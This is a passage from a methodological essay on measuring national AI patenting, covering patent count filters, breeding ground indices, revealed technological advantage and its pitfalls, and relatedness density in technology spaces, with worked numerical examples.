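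Leusin, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, cite evidence that universities, rather than companies, produce a large majority of China's AI patents. They think university researchers' incentives very likely affect the total. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes a shift from expansion to quality, and reports that 2.29 million of China's more than 5 million valid invention patents are "high-value". But that is an official category, and officials may start trying to raise the high-value count as they once did the total.

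The usual response is to count only patents that pass some test of quality. Counting grants removes applications that an examiner rejected or the applicant abandoned. But patent offices differ in how many applications they grant and how long they take, so a country whose applicants use a fast or lenient office will look stronger. Counting grants also still includes patents filed only in the applicant's home country, which is why China can have 74% of AI grants.

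Citations by later patents are a common measure of a patent's influence. Stanford HAI finds that American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. It compares the American figure with the country's 12.1% share of grants in 2024 alone. A fairer comparison is with the American share over a similar period, 2010 to 2023, which was about 19% by applicant and still far below the country's share of citations.

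Citation counts favour older patents, since most AI patents take two to three years to receive their first citation. They also favour countries whose applicants or examiners usually add many citations, because patents everywhere tend to cite others from the same country.

A third filter keeps only inventions that the applicant tried to protect in several countries. Foreign applications are expensive, so an applicant who files them probably expects the invention to earn money abroad. This filter removes many patents filed only to collect a domestic subsidy, but it favours exporters and multinationals. A company that makes software for Chinese hospitals may have no reason to pay for an American patent, however good the software is. Subsidies for foreign filings would also weaken the filter.

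The choice of foreign offices also affects the counts. "Triadic" families, which researchers developed in the 1990s, require applications in the United States, Europe and Japan. An American company needs two foreign applications to qualify, but a Chinese or South Korean company needs three. Roberge notes that statisticians now often use five offices, adding China and South Korea.

### Current totals and the publication delay

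Applicants filed a record 3.9 million patent applications in all technologies in 2025, 6% more than in 2024, according to WIPO (2026). Xinhua's report on the same November 2026 indicators gives 1.9 million for China, 489,766 for the United States, 466,301 for Japan, 319,210 for South Korea and 132,714 for Germany. These figures count applications rather than inventions.

The most recent count of generative AI patents is WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI*, published in July 2026. Patent offices published 37,808 generative AI patent families in 2025, twice the 18,862 published in 2024. These made up 8.7% of the more than 435,000 AI families published in 2025. Inventors in China accounted for over 43,000 generative AI families across the two years, roughly three-quarters of the total. WIPO uses whole counting here, so a family with inventors in several countries counts towards each country's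 total.

Only about 9% of the generative AI families published in 2025 had been published in two or more jurisdictions. WIPO attributes this partly to China's domestic filing and partly to how recent the patents are. Many applicants file at home first and abroad later, so some of these families will become international in the next few years. A filter based on foreign filings therefore excludes the newest inventions disproportionately.

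IFI Claims, a patent data company, has much lower figures. It counted 209,518 AI applications and 107,279 grants in 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026). WIPO found twice as many families as IFI found applications, even though each family contains at least one application, so their definitions of AI or their coverage must differ. IFI's count of grants first passed 100,000 in 2025, but the AI Index counted 122,511 for 2023.

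Researchers also have to choose which date to count patents by. Counts by priority date are incomplete for the latest years because of the 18-month publication delay. WIPO avoids this by counting generative AI patent families in the year they were first published, so its 2025 figure mostly reflects inventions from 2023 and 2024.

A single company can make a country's latest patent count misleading. Japan's generative AI families rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, and the country overtook South Korea in the ranking. But nearly 3,000 of the new families belong to SoftBank, which filed almost all of them two years earlier, in 2023. Without SoftBank, Japan's total would have roughly doubled instead of rising almost tenfold.

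Some compilers leave out recent years. The AI patent series that Our World in Data (2025) updated in October 2025 ends in 2020, because later years were probably incomplete. This makes comparisons between countries over time safer, but it omits the whole period since ChatGPT appeared. Keeping the incomplete years can distort the ranking as well as the trend. If applicants in one country request early publication more often, that country will seem to move ahead until the others' applications appear.

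### The two breeding ground indices

Leusin, Günther and colleagues (2020) designed two indices to distinguish countries that mainly protect AI at home from those that exchange it with other markets. They used AI patents from PATSTAT in three 12-year periods, the last ending in 2015, and assigned each patent to the office where it was first filed.

The National Breeding Ground index (NBG) multiplies a country's specialisation in AI, measured by its RTA, by its number of AI priority filings:

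NBG = RTA × AI priority filings

This offsets RTA's tendency to favour countries with few patents. Serbia, Lithuania and Belarus were specialised in AI in the last period, but had too few patents to score well on the NBG.

The International Breeding Ground index (IBG) uses the flow of patents in both directions. Incoming patents are AI inventions first filed elsewhere that applicants then protected in the country. Outgoing patents are AI inventions first filed in the country that applicants then protected abroad. For each year, the index is:

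IBG = (incoming AI patents × outgoing AI patents) ÷ AI priority filings

The result for a period is the average of its yearly values. Because the index multiplies the two flows, a country needs both to score well. Suppose country A has an RTA of 1.5 and 1,000 AI priority filings, with 20 patents coming in and 30 going out. Its NBG is 1,500 and its IBG is 0.6. Country B has the same RTA but 400 priority filings, with 200 patents coming in and 160 going out. Its NBG is only 600, but its IBG is 80.

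In the real results, China had by far the highest NBG in the last period, followed by the United States, while Japan had declined from its strong position in the 1980s and 1990s. The United States had the highest IBG, followed by Australia and the EPO. China was not among the leading international breeding grounds. Leusin and colleagues suggest that Chinese applicants had little reason to seek foreign protection, and that institutional barriers or weak enforcement may have discouraged foreign companies from filing in China.

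A second version of the NBG gives more weight to PCT applications, on the assumption that they protect more valuable inventions. It multiplies each PCT filing by five and divides each non-PCT filing by five, so one PCT filing counts as much as 25 others. China still came first, but its lead over the United States shrank. The weights are arbitrary, and different ones could widen or narrow the gap.

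China's IBG is low partly because of the formula. If a country doubles its domestic filings while its incoming and outgoing patents stay the same, its IBG halves, even though it is no less connected to other markets. Because the weighted IBG divides by the weighted NBG, extra PCT filings can even lower a country's international score unless they also increase its flows of patents.

Both indices use the office of first filing, so neither shows where people invented the technology. An invention by engineers in Toronto counts as American if their employer files first in the United States. Leusin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that inventors' locations could show where AI is developed. Combining those locations with the offices where applicants seek protection would separate invention from protection more directly than either index does.

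## Calculating a country's specialisations, in general and within AI

Once researchers have identified AI patents and assigned them to countries, they can calculate each country's revealed technological advantage (RTA) in each field:

RTA = (country's patents in the field ÷ country's patents in all fields) ÷ (world's patents in the field ÷ world's patents in all fields)

An invented world with 1,000 patents shows how it works:

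| | Computing | Medical technology | Machinery | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60 | 20 | 120 | 200 |
| Country B | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| Other countries | 110 | 140 | 450 | 700 |
| World | 200 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |

Computing accounts for 30% of country B's patents and 20% of the world's, so B's RTA in computing is 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5. Its RTA is 2.0 in medical technology and 0.5 in machinery. Country A has twice as many computing patents as B but the same RTA, because it also has twice as many patents overall.

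The OECD's *Revealed technology advantage in selected fields* defines the index as a country's share of the patents in a field divided by its share of all patents. This gives the same result of 1.5, because B holds 15% of the world's computing patents and 10% of all patents.

Every country with any patents has an RTA of at least 1 in at least one field, even if its patents are few and worth little. A country's patent shares across all fields add up to 100%, so if its share is lower than the world's in some fields, it must be higher in others.

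### Three kinds of specialisation

Researchers use the same formula to answer three different questions about AI, and the answers are easy to confuse. The difference lies in which patents they count:

| | Share to calculate for the country and for the world |
|---|---|
| Specialisation in AI | AI patents ÷ all patents |
| General specialisation in a field | Patents in the field ÷ all patents |
| Specialisation within AI | AI patents in the field ÷ all AI patents |

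If a country has 10,000 patents, 50 of them in AI, and the world has 1 million, 10,000 of them in AI, then AI makes up 0.5% of the country's patents and 1% of the world's. The country's RTA in AI is therefore 0.5, so it is not specialised in AI. Medical technology makes up 10% of all the country's patents, against 5% worldwide, so the country has a general specialisation in medical technology, with an RTA of 2.0. Ten of its 50 AI patents, or 20%, are medical, against 8% of AI patents worldwide, so its RTA in medical technology within AI is 2.5.

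A report could accurately describe this country as specialised in medical technology within AI, even though it has only ten of the world's 800 medical AI patents and AI makes up a smaller share of its patents than it does elsewhere.

### AI as an imaginary country

The formula can also show which fields AI draws on. The *Methodological Appendix* to the 2025 article by Leusin, Jindra and Hain treats all AI patents as if they came from one imaginary country and compares that country's mix of fields with the mix across all patents. From 1974 to 1988, AI had an RTA of 16.6 in computer technology, 1.6 in basic communication processes and 1.1 in digital communication, but only 0.06 in electrical machinery.

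According to *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, AI had an RTA of at least 1 in seven of the 35 fields in one or more of the three 15-year intervals from 1974 to 2018. Four fields met this threshold in every interval: computer technology, control, measurement, and IT methods for management, which covers software for running businesses. All seven belong to electrical engineering or instruments.

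A country's RTA within AI compares its AI patents only with other AI patents. Multiplying it by AI's own RTA in the same field compares them with patents of all kinds. For example, a country with an RTA within AI of 0.9 in computer technology in the first interval would not count as specialised, but its AI patents would still be about 15 times as concentrated in that field as patents in general (0.9 × 16.6). An RTA within AI below 1 can therefore mean that a country's AI patents are only slightly less concentrated than average in a field that dominates AI everywhere.

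### Break-in and break-through specialisations

Leusin, Jindra and Hain combine a country's general specialisations with its specialisations within AI. A field in which a country has both is a break-in specialisation, because AI has entered an area where the country was already strong. A specialisation within AI without a general one is a break-through specialisation, a term unrelated to breakthrough inventions. In the remaining fields, the country has either a general specialisation only or none.

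The appendix gives both RTAs for Japan in six fields from 2004 to 2018:

| Field | General RTA | RTA within AI | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical machinery | 1.30 | 1.32 | Break-in |
| Control | 0.90 | 1.12 | Break-through |
| Medical technology | 0.81 | 1.31 | Break-through |
| Organic fine chemistry | 0.58 | 3.34 | Break-through |
| Measurement | 0.87 | 0.97 | None |
| Analysis of biological materials | 0.53 | 0.95 | None |

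Electrical machinery makes up an unusually large share of Japan's patents, both overall and in AI. Organic fine chemistry's share of Japan's patents overall is well below average, but its share of Japan's AI patents is more than three times its share of AI patents worldwide. In the previous interval, 1989 to 2003, Japan specialised in electrical machinery in general (RTA 1.14) but not within AI (RTA 0.98).

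The distinction matters for policy because Leusin, Jindra and Hain argue that break-in specialisations last longer. The University of Bremen describes break-through specialisations as following global technology patterns independently of a country's domestic capabilities, but the two numbers used to classify them measure only domestic strength, not whether a country is following a global pattern. For example, Japan's specialisation in organic fine chemistry counts as a break-through even though AI worldwide has never been specialised in any branch of chemistry.

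A break-in does not prove that a country's AI work grew out of its older strength. If the country's AI patents were spread across fields in much the same way as its other patents, many of its general specialisations would reappear within AI. Both sets of patents could also have a common cause, such as one large electronics company that files patents in every area it works in.

### Very small and very large countries

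In the appendix's data for 1974 to 1988, Armenia has an RTA of 12.8 in electrical machinery because its only patent is in that field. Electrical machinery therefore makes up 100% of Armenia's patents, compared with about 7.8% of the world's, and 100 ÷ 7.8 is 12.8. Australia has 1,403 patents in the same field but an RTA of 0.48.

The same problem can affect large countries when researchers count only their AI patents. Japan had 307 AI patents from 1974 to 1988, or fewer than nine per field on average. The appendix lists 16 specialisations within AI based on these patents, of which ten are break-ins and six are break-throughs. Most early AI patents were in computing, so some of the 16 probably depend on a handful of patents. Japan's RTA within AI cannot be calculated for organic fine chemistry in this interval, because no country had an AI patent in that field and the formula would divide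 by zero.

Very large countries have the opposite problem, because their share of all patents limits how high their RTA can go. In the OECD's version of the formula, a country's RTA cannot exceed 1 divided by its share of all the patents counted, because it can hold at most 100% of the patents in a field. The limit is 100 for a country with 1% of the patents and 1.67 for one with 60%. By Stanford HAI's count, China had 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024, which would limit its RTA within AI to 1.35 in every field.

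A dominant country also moves the world average towards its own share. If computing makes up 30% of its patents and 10% of everyone else's, and it holds 60% of all patents, then the world average is 22% and its RTA is only 1.36. A country with the same 30% in computing but only 1% of all patents would have an RTA of 2.94. Comparing each country with the rest of the world, excluding its own patents, would give 3.0 for both. This extra calculation is sensible whenever one country holds a large part of the total.

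### Losing a specialisation while patenting more

RTA can fall while a country's patents in a field increase. In one period, a country might file 1,000 patents, 100 of them in control systems. If control systems make up 8% of the world's patents, the country's RTA is 1.25. In the next period it files 3,000 patents, 210 of them in control systems. Its control patents have more than doubled, but their share of its total has fallen from 10% to 7%. If the world's share is still 8%, the country's RTA falls to 0.88 and it loses the specialisation.

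A country's RTA can also fall because patenting changes elsewhere. If control stays at 10% of the country's patents but rises from 8% to 12% of the world's, the country's RTA in control falls from 1.25 to 0.83. Japan's general RTA in control fell from 1.04 in 1989–2003 to 0.90 in 2004–2018, but this does not show whether Japanese inventors filed fewer control patents.

RTAs within AI are especially sensitive to patenting in other countries. Inventors in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States account for more than 92% of the AI patents that Leusin and colleagues found. When inventors in one of these countries suddenly file many more patents, they change the average against which the other three countries' RTAs are measured, even if patenting in those three stays the same.

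### The cut-off at 1

An RTA of 1 is a natural dividing line between above and below average, but crossing it does not mean a country has become good at something. As a cutoff, it also treats very different values alike, so AI's 16.6 in computer technology and Japan's 1.01 in measurement from 1989 to 2003 each count as one specialisation.

Small movements around the RTA threshold of 1 can look like important changes. Japan's RTA within AI in electrical machinery was 1.40 in the first interval, 0.98 in the second and 1.32 in the third, while its general RTA stayed above 1. The four-way classification therefore shows Japan having a break-in specialisation, losing it and regaining it, although the second value was only 2% below the threshold. Repeating the classification with cut-offs such as 0.9 and 1.1 would show which results depend on values this close to 1.

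Sources also differ on whether a value of exactly 1 counts as a specialisation. Leusin and colleagues count it, but the OECD does not. This rarely matters in real data, unless the method of selecting patents gives every country a value of exactly 1.

### Minimum counts and symmetric versions

The simplest protection against cases like Armenia's is a minimum number of patents. The OECD, which calculates RTA from international (PCT) applications, includes only economies with more than 500 patents in the period. However, a minimum for the country's total does not guarantee enough patents in each field. In a field that makes up 0.3% of the world's patents, a country with 501 patents would reach an RTA of 1.3 with only two. For specialisation within AI, the minimum should apply to AI patents, and preferably to those in each field.

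Leusin and colleagues also tried to avoid small counts by replacing the 35 fields with narrower subclasses of the International Patent Classification, keeping only the ten that appear most often in AI patents. These ten account for 77% of all the subclass codes on AI patents, although 456 of the 645 subclasses appear on at least one. Specialisations within AI still often coincided with general ones, so small counts alone probably do not explain that pattern. However, five of the ten subclasses belong to computer technology, so this check provides little evidence about AI in fields such as chemistry or transport, where the counts are smallest and the results are most uncertain.

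A different difficulty is that the RTA scale is lopsided. Values below average lie between 0 and 1, while values above average can rise far beyond 1. A country with twice the world's share in one field and half in another has RTAs of 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests an overall specialisation. A symmetric version corrects this:

Symmetric RTA = (RTA − 1) ÷ (RTA + 1)

The scale now runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as the world average. RTAs of 2 and 0.5 become 0.33 and −0.33, which are equally far from 0. Schubert and Grupp (2009), in *Tests and confidence intervals for a class of scientometric, technological and economic specialisation ratios*, square the RTA first, which turns the same two values into 0.6 and −0.6. They note that many such formulas exist and say they know of no mathematical way to choose the best. Logarithms, which Leusin and colleagues use to compare subclasses,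 also make the scale symmetric but are undefined for an RTA of 0.

Symmetric versions are useful for charts and for statistical models that a few extreme values could otherwise dominate, but they do not make the underlying data more reliable. On the simple version, Armenia's 12.8 becomes 0.86, which remains far above Australia's −0.35, and the same countries still count as specialised.

### Confidence intervals and chance

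Confidence intervals show how uncertain an RTA is. Schubert and Grupp treat each patent as either belonging to the field or not, and prove that, with enough patents, the RTA approximately follows a normal distribution. Researchers can then test whether a country's RTA differs from 1, differs from another country's, or has changed over time.

A country's RTA is less precise when it is based on fewer patents. If 12 of a country's 100 AI patents are medical, against 10% worldwide, its RTA for medical patents within AI is 1.2. A simplified calculation, which treats the world's share as known, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.8, so the country could easily be below average. With 1,200 medical patents out of 10,000, the RTA is still 1.2, but the interval is only 1.14 to 1.26.

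These intervals are meaningful even when researchers have counted every patent, because chance affects which inventions people make and patent. But they assume that each patent is independent of the others, which Schubert and Grupp admit is a very strong assumption. Companies often file groups of related patents, and firms in the same region learn from one another. SoftBank's nearly 3,000 generative AI families, for example, are closer to a single decision by one company than to 3,000 separate decisions. The true uncertainty is therefore usually greater than the interval suggests.

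The *Methodological Appendix* uses a permutation test to account for chance. For each of the four countries, the test replaces the real AI patents with the same number of patents drawn at random from all the patents the country has filed. It then recalculates the RTAs within AI and repeats the process 1,000 times. The results give the range of values to expect if "AI" were a random selection of the country's patents. If a real RTA lies well outside that range, the country's AI patents probably differ from the rest of its patents in that field.

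This also gives a better standard for judging break-ins. Random selections will often share a country's general specialisations, so they will produce some break-ins too. Ten break-ins would be impressive if random selections usually produced four, but not if they usually produced ten.

None of these corrections shows how much a country invents. The simplest remedy is to publish the number of patents beside each RTA. In the hypothetical example at the start of this section, "RTA 1.5, 60 patents" and "RTA 1.5, 30 patents" describe two countries that are equally specialised in computing, but the first has twice as many computing patents. The National Breeding Ground index multiplies the two numbers, which is less clear than reporting them separately because a high product could come from either one.

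### What predicts a new specialisation within AI

*AI technology specialization and national competitiveness* (Chun, Hur and Hwang, 2024, PLoS ONE) examines what makes a country likely to gain or lose a specialisation within AI. It treats specialisation as an element of competitiveness. Despite what its title may suggest, it does not test whether countries with more specialisations have higher growth, exports or productivity. Its model includes national income per person only as a possible cause of specialisation.

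The data cover 1980 to 2019 and consist of 407,386 AI patents from the American patent office, found by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and 468,104 scientific articles on AI. Each country's revealed technological advantage (RTA) was calculated for each of 654 patent subclasses in five-year periods. A country "entered" a subclass when its RTA rose from below 1 to above 1, and "exited" when it fell back below 1.

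Chun and colleagues then tested three main influences. The first was relatedness density, which measures how close a subclass is to those in which the country is already specialised. The other two were the complexity of the subclass and its closeness to the country's scientific strengths in AI. The model allowed for population, income and the number of patents, and for lasting differences between countries, between technologies and between periods.

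All three influences made entry more likely. Near the average, each extra point of relatedness density, on a scale from 0 to 100, raised the odds of entry by about 38%. (The odds are the probability of entry divided by the probability of no entry.) An extra point of closeness to science raised the odds by 4.4%, and an extra point of complexity by 1.4%. Relatedness density and complexity also made exit less likely, but closeness to science had no clear effect on exit. These relationships held when Chun and colleagues identified AI patents by keywords in titles alone or by classification codes.

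The researchers conclude that new science does more for specialisation in AI than technological complexity does. However, comparing the effects of a one-point increase in each variable exaggerates the difference, because complexity varies more than closeness to science. Multiplying each effect by its variable's standard deviation makes the effect of science less than twice that of complexity, rather than about three times. For the ten countries with the most patents, a point of complexity has about twice the effect of a point of closeness to science. The conclusion therefore fits countries trying to catch up better than the leaders.

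Chun and colleagues also report that closeness to science helps only up to a point, after which it makes entry less likely. But their coefficients put that point about three standard deviations above the average, where there are probably few cases. For most countries and technologies, the results show a benefit that gradually levels off.

Small patent counts are a more serious concern. The study divides its patents among 204 countries, 654 subclasses and eight periods, an average of about 0.4 patents for each of more than a million combinations. Even though many patents count in several subclasses, a small country could often enter a subclass with a single patent and exit by filing none in the next period. The effect of relatedness is probably too large and consistent for this noise to explain fully, but many individual entries and exits may not reflect any real change in what a country can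 do.

China has 32,102 AI patents in these American data, fewer than Germany's 35,995. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that China is undercounted because the records of inventors and applicants are incomplete. Their results for the ten leading countries therefore describe the leaders in American patenting.

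## Measuring how related AI is to what a country already does

Chun and colleagues found that countries tend to gain specialisations within AI that are close to the ones they already have. To measure closeness, most researchers count how often pairs of technological fields appear on the same patents and correct the counts for the size of the fields. They then check how many of a field's closest neighbours the country already specialises in.

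### Counting pairs of fields

The starting point is a table with a row for each patent and a column for each field. A 1 means that the patent has at least one classification code from that field:

| | Computing | Control | Medical technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patent 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patent 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patent 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Computing and control appear together on two patents, computing and medical technology on one, and control and medical technology on none. A co-occurrence matrix lists these counts for every pair of fields. If M is the table of patents, the co-occurrence matrix is MᵀM. With 35 fields, there are 595 pairs.

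The *Methodological Appendix* to the 2025 article by Leusin, Jindra and Hain gives the full co-occurrence matrix for all patents from 1974 to 2018. Computer technology co-occurs 2.36 million times with digital communication and 2.30 million times with IT methods for management, but only 7,036 times with food chemistry.

These figures can't be numbers of patents, although the appendix describes them that way. The entry for computer technology with itself is 25.3 million, which would be most of the roughly 30 million patents in the data. The data probably repeat a patent's fields for each inventor. One Japanese patent in the sample has two identical rows for audio-visual technology and two for optics, so it adds 2 × 2 = 4 co-occurrences instead of one. A patent with five inventors would add 25. Inventions by large teams therefore count far more than inventions by individuals. Replacing every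 number above 1 in the patent table with a 1 would solve the problem.

### Correcting for the size of the fields

Large fields co-occur often with almost everything, so raw counts exaggerate how closely they are related to other fields. Researchers correct for this by normalising the counts. The appendix uses a version of the cosine index:

Relatedness = co-occurrences of the two fields ÷ √(total links of one field × total links of the other)

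A field's total links are its co-occurrences with all 34 other fields. Computer technology has about 15.9 million links and IT methods for management has about 5.1 million. The two fields co-occur 2.30 million times, so their relatedness is 2.30 ÷ √(15.9 × 5.1), or 0.256. Digital communication co-occurs with computer technology slightly more often, 2.36 million times, but has 8.2 million links, so their relatedness is only 2.36 ÷ √(15.9 × 8.2), or 0.207. Computer technology accounts for 29% of digital communication's links, compared with 45% of those of IT methods. Digital communication is most closely related to telecommunications.

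The formula comes from EconGeo, a package for the statistical software R. Balland, Crespo and Steijn, in *Compute the relatedness between entities*, document its code, which offers several other ways to normalise the same counts. One of them is association strength:

Association strength = (co-occurrences × total links of all fields) ÷ (total links of one field × total links of the other)

This compares the actual number of co-occurrences with the number to expect if fields were paired at random. A value of 1 means that two fields appear together as often as chance would predict, and a value of 2 means twice as often. The 35 fields in the appendix have about 289.5 million links in total, counting each pair once from each side, which gives these results for computer technology:

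| Field | Co-occurrences with computer technology (millions) | Field's total links (millions) | Cosine | Association strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT methods for management | 2.30 | 5.1 | 0.256 | 8.2 |
| Digital communication | 2.36 | 8.2 | 0.207 | 5.2 |
| Audio-visual technology | 2.07 | 12.9 | 0.145 | 2.9 |
| Telecommunications | 1.71 | 9.7 | 0.137 | 3.2 |
| Control | 1.31 | 8.0 | 0.117 | 3.0 |
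| Measurement | 1.22 | 13.2 | 0.085 | 1.7 |
| Basic communication processes | 0.44 | 2.2 | 0.073 | 3.5 |
| Electrical machinery | 0.45 | 14.5 | 0.029 | 0.6 |

The last two rows show why normalisation matters. Basic communication processes and electrical machinery co-occur with computer technology almost equally often. But because basic communication processes is a small field, its count is 3.5 times the number expected by chance, while the count for electrical machinery, a large field, is only a little over half the expected number.

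The two measures also rank the neighbours differently. Basic communication processes rises from seventh by cosine to third by association strength, while audio-visual technology falls from third to sixth. Association strength divides by the product of the two totals, and the cosine divides only by the square root of that product, so large fields keep more of their advantage under the cosine.

There is a good case for association strength. Van Eck and Waltman (2009), in *How to normalize cooccurrence data*, compared it with the cosine and two other indices, and concluded on theoretical and empirical grounds that a probabilistic measure of this kind works best. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* follows their advice. Association strength also has a natural dividing line at 1, the value expected if fields were paired at random. The cosine has no such line. Under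 random pairing it would be about 0.05 for computer technology and measurement but 0.02 for computer technology and basic communication processes, so the same cosine can mean different things for different pairs.

Association strength also has a small flaw: it calculates the number of pairings expected by chance as if a field could be paired with itself, although the matrix excludes such pairs. EconGeo's default method corrects this, which lowers the value for computer technology and IT methods from 8.2 to 7.9. The correction would matter more in a classification with only a few large fields.

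### Comparing whole profiles

In the draft that came between the preprint and the article, Leusin and colleagues describe a different cosine, which they take from Breschi and co-authors. It compares the two fields' entire rows in the co-occurrence matrix:

Sᵢⱼ = Σₖ CᵢₖCⱼₖ ÷ (√Σₖ Cᵢₖ² × √Σₖ Cⱼₖ²)

Here Cᵢₖ is the number of times fields i and k co-occur. The result is high when two fields combine with the same other fields in similar proportions, even if they rarely combine with each other. For this reason, *Edges*, the documentation for the text-analysis platform Cortext, calls the measure "indirect".

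Two fields can look almost unrelated by their direct cosine but close when their profiles are compared. IT methods for management and audio-visual technology, for example, appear together about a quarter less often than chance would predict, and their direct cosine is only 0.021. But both often appear with computer technology, so the cosine of their profiles is about 0.68 (leaving out each field's links with itself).

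Direct measures show which technologies inventors already combine. Profiles can also pick up fields that draw on the same knowledge but serve as alternatives, so that a single invention rarely needs both. However, a technology that is often combined with others can dominate a profile. Computer technology accounts for about three-quarters of the similarity between IT methods and audio-visual technology, which may only mean that both use computers.

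The values in the appendix match the direct formula, not the one in the draft, so anyone repeating the work from the draft's description would get a different network.

### Drawing the network

A technology space is a network in which each field is a point and each link shows how related two fields are. The appendix draws this network with a standard layout program that pulls related fields together and pushes unrelated ones apart, and omits links of below-average strength to make the drawing readable. Electrical engineering, chemistry and mechanical engineering each form a recognisable cluster.

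The flat drawing can't reproduce all 595 relationships in the matrix exactly, so two fields may end up next to each other because of their links to other fields. In the preprint, Leusin, Jindra and Hain chose six "AI-surrounding" fields partly because their points lay near AI's main fields in the drawing. A different layout could have produced a different six, so a cut-off in the relatedness values would have been easier to repeat.

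The size of each point shows a field's centrality, which is high when the field has strong links to other well-connected fields. In Leusin and colleagues' draft, computer technology has the highest score, 1.000, followed by electrical machinery at 0.955. Micro-structural and nano-technology has the lowest, at 0.346. The draft changed the preprint's label for this measure from "degree of complexity" to "degree of connectivity", which is more accurate because a field can have many connections without being hard to master.

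### Relatedness density

The technology space describes fields, not countries. Relatedness density connects the two by asking how much of a field's relatedness falls on fields in which a country already specialises:

Relatedness density = (relatedness to fields in which the country specialises ÷ relatedness to all other fields) × 100

A simple example uses only the six fields closest to computer technology by cosine similarity. Their relatedness values (0.256, 0.207, 0.145, 0.137, 0.117 and 0.085) add up to 0.947. A country specialised in digital communication, audio-visual technology and telecommunications has a density of (0.207 + 0.145 + 0.137) / 0.947, or about 52%. A country specialised in IT methods alone would score 27%, and one specialised only in unrelated fields would score 0, however many it had.

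The result depends heavily on which fields count as neighbours. If the first country has no other specialisations, its density over all 34 other fields is 34%, because computer technology has weak links to many fields that the shorter list leaves out.

D'Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli (2026), in *The Interplay Between AI and Technological Relatedness in Shaping Regional Innovation*, use a simpler version. They treat two technologies as related only if their association strength is above 1, and they count every related technology equally. This gives computer technology 11 related fields, including medical technology, and furniture and games. The same country specialises in three of them, so it scores 27%. All three scores are correct, but they can't be compared with one another.

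Density also has the weaknesses of RTA. If the country's RTA in digital communication falls from 1.01 to 0.99, the field no longer counts, and the density over six neighbours drops from 52% to 30%. Using the RTA itself, with an upper limit, would avoid such jumps.

The example measures closeness to computer technology rather than to AI, which is not one of the 35 fields. Researchers therefore have to use AI's main fields as a substitute or add AI to the network as an extra field. The numbers needed to add it already exist, because AI's RTA in a field, calculated by treating all AI patents as one imaginary country, has the same form as association strength. This RTA compares how often AI and the field appear together with what chance would predict.

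Using these RTAs to calculate density would give computer technology too much weight. In 1974–1988, AI had an RTA of 16.6 in computer technology, while its RTAs in the five electrical engineering fields listed beside it in the appendix added up to 3.2. Computer technology would therefore supply 84% of the total across these six fields, and a country's closeness to AI would depend almost entirely on whether its own RTA in computer technology was above 1. Treating every field in which AI has an RTA above 1 as equally related would reduce this dominance, but it would also give digital communication, at 1.1, the same weight as computer technology.

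### A global space and an AI-specific space

Researchers can build the network from all patents (a global technology space) or from AI patents only (an AI-specific space). The global space shows how close a field is to what a country already does, even if the country has no AI patents. The AI-specific space shows which technologies inventors combine when they work on AI.

Leusin and colleagues use a global space and an AI-specific space. The global space pools all patents from 1974 to 2018 and stays fixed, so only the countries' positions in it change. They rebuild the AI-specific space for each 15-year interval to follow changes in AI itself.

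In the first interval, 1974 to 1988, the AI patents linked 25 of the 35 fields. Computer technology and control were central. From the second interval on, all 35 fields had links to AI. By the third, computer technology was clearly the most connected. Control linked AI with mechanical engineering, and measurement linked it with chemistry.

Some of this growth would have happened even if AI had not changed. Japan and the United States together had only 414 AI patents in the first interval, fewer than the number of possible pairs of fields, so many rare combinations would be missing from the sample. To compare the intervals more fairly, one could repeatedly draw 414 patents at random from the third interval and count how many fields each draw connects.

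Leusin, Jindra and Hain report in their preprint that AI's fields became more related overall, while its four core fields (computer technology, IT methods for management, control and measurement) became less related to one another. They interpret this as AI's core technologies becoming more distinct. But normalised relatedness between two fields can fall even when inventions combining them become more common. Suppose computing and control co-occur 100 times among AI patents, each has 200 links, and all fields together have 1,000. Their association strength is 100 × 1,000 ÷ (200 × 200), or 2.5. If their co-occurrences double to 200 while each field's links and the overall total triple, it falls to 1.7. The two fields are combined more often, but their combinations with other fields have grown faster, which could simply mean that AI is spreading to new uses.

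The unchanging global space has a different problem, hindsight. A country's measured closeness to computing in 1980 depends partly on patents filed in 2015. Recent decades also influence the result more because they have more patents. Leusin and colleagues kept the space fixed for simplicity and because they were mainly interested in changes in AI. A forecast, or a test of whether relatedness predicts later specialisation, should use only patents filed by the date at which relatedness is measured.

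### Other ways to measure relatedness

Co-location measures how often the same places specialise in two fields. Hidalgo and co-authors built their product space this way, using countries' exports. If 25 countries specialise in optics, 20 in computing, and 10 in both, then 40% of optics specialists also specialise in computing, and 50% of computing specialists also specialise in optics. The usual measure takes the smaller of the two, 0.40, so that a field with very few specialists does not appear close to everything else those countries specialise in.

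Co-location can reveal shared needs that do not appear on patents, such as good universities or a reliable electricity supply. But it can make two fields look related only because rich countries specialise in both. There is also a risk of circularity, because a measure based on where specialisations coincide will tend to "predict" that they coincide, unless researchers calculate it from earlier data or from other countries.

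Using co-occurrence on patents reduces this problem but does not remove it. Leusin and colleagues cite Juhász and co-authors (2021), who found that relatedness and location influence each other. Technologies found in the same places became more related, and those that became more related were more likely to be found in the same places.

Another option is to count how often patents in one field cite patents in another. Unlike co-occurrence, citations have a direction, so they could show that medical technology draws heavily on computing while computing draws little on medical technology. But new patents have few citations, which is a serious weakness in a field that changes as quickly as AI. Researchers can also count how often the same inventors work in both fields. This is closer to the idea of shared skills, but researchers have to tell apart inventors with the same name.

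Another approach tries to measure how embedded AI is in a region's technologies. An article in *Regions* uses an AI Centrality Index, developed by Buarque and co-authors in 2020, to distinguish regions where AI is an isolated niche from those where it is part of the wider technological structure. Leusin and colleagues criticise the index's underlying approach, which compares a region's network with and without its AI patents. Removing the patents means assuming that their inventors would have produced nothing else without AI. It can also overstate AI's importance in regions with few patents, where removing even a handful changes the network a lot.

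### Using the same codes twice

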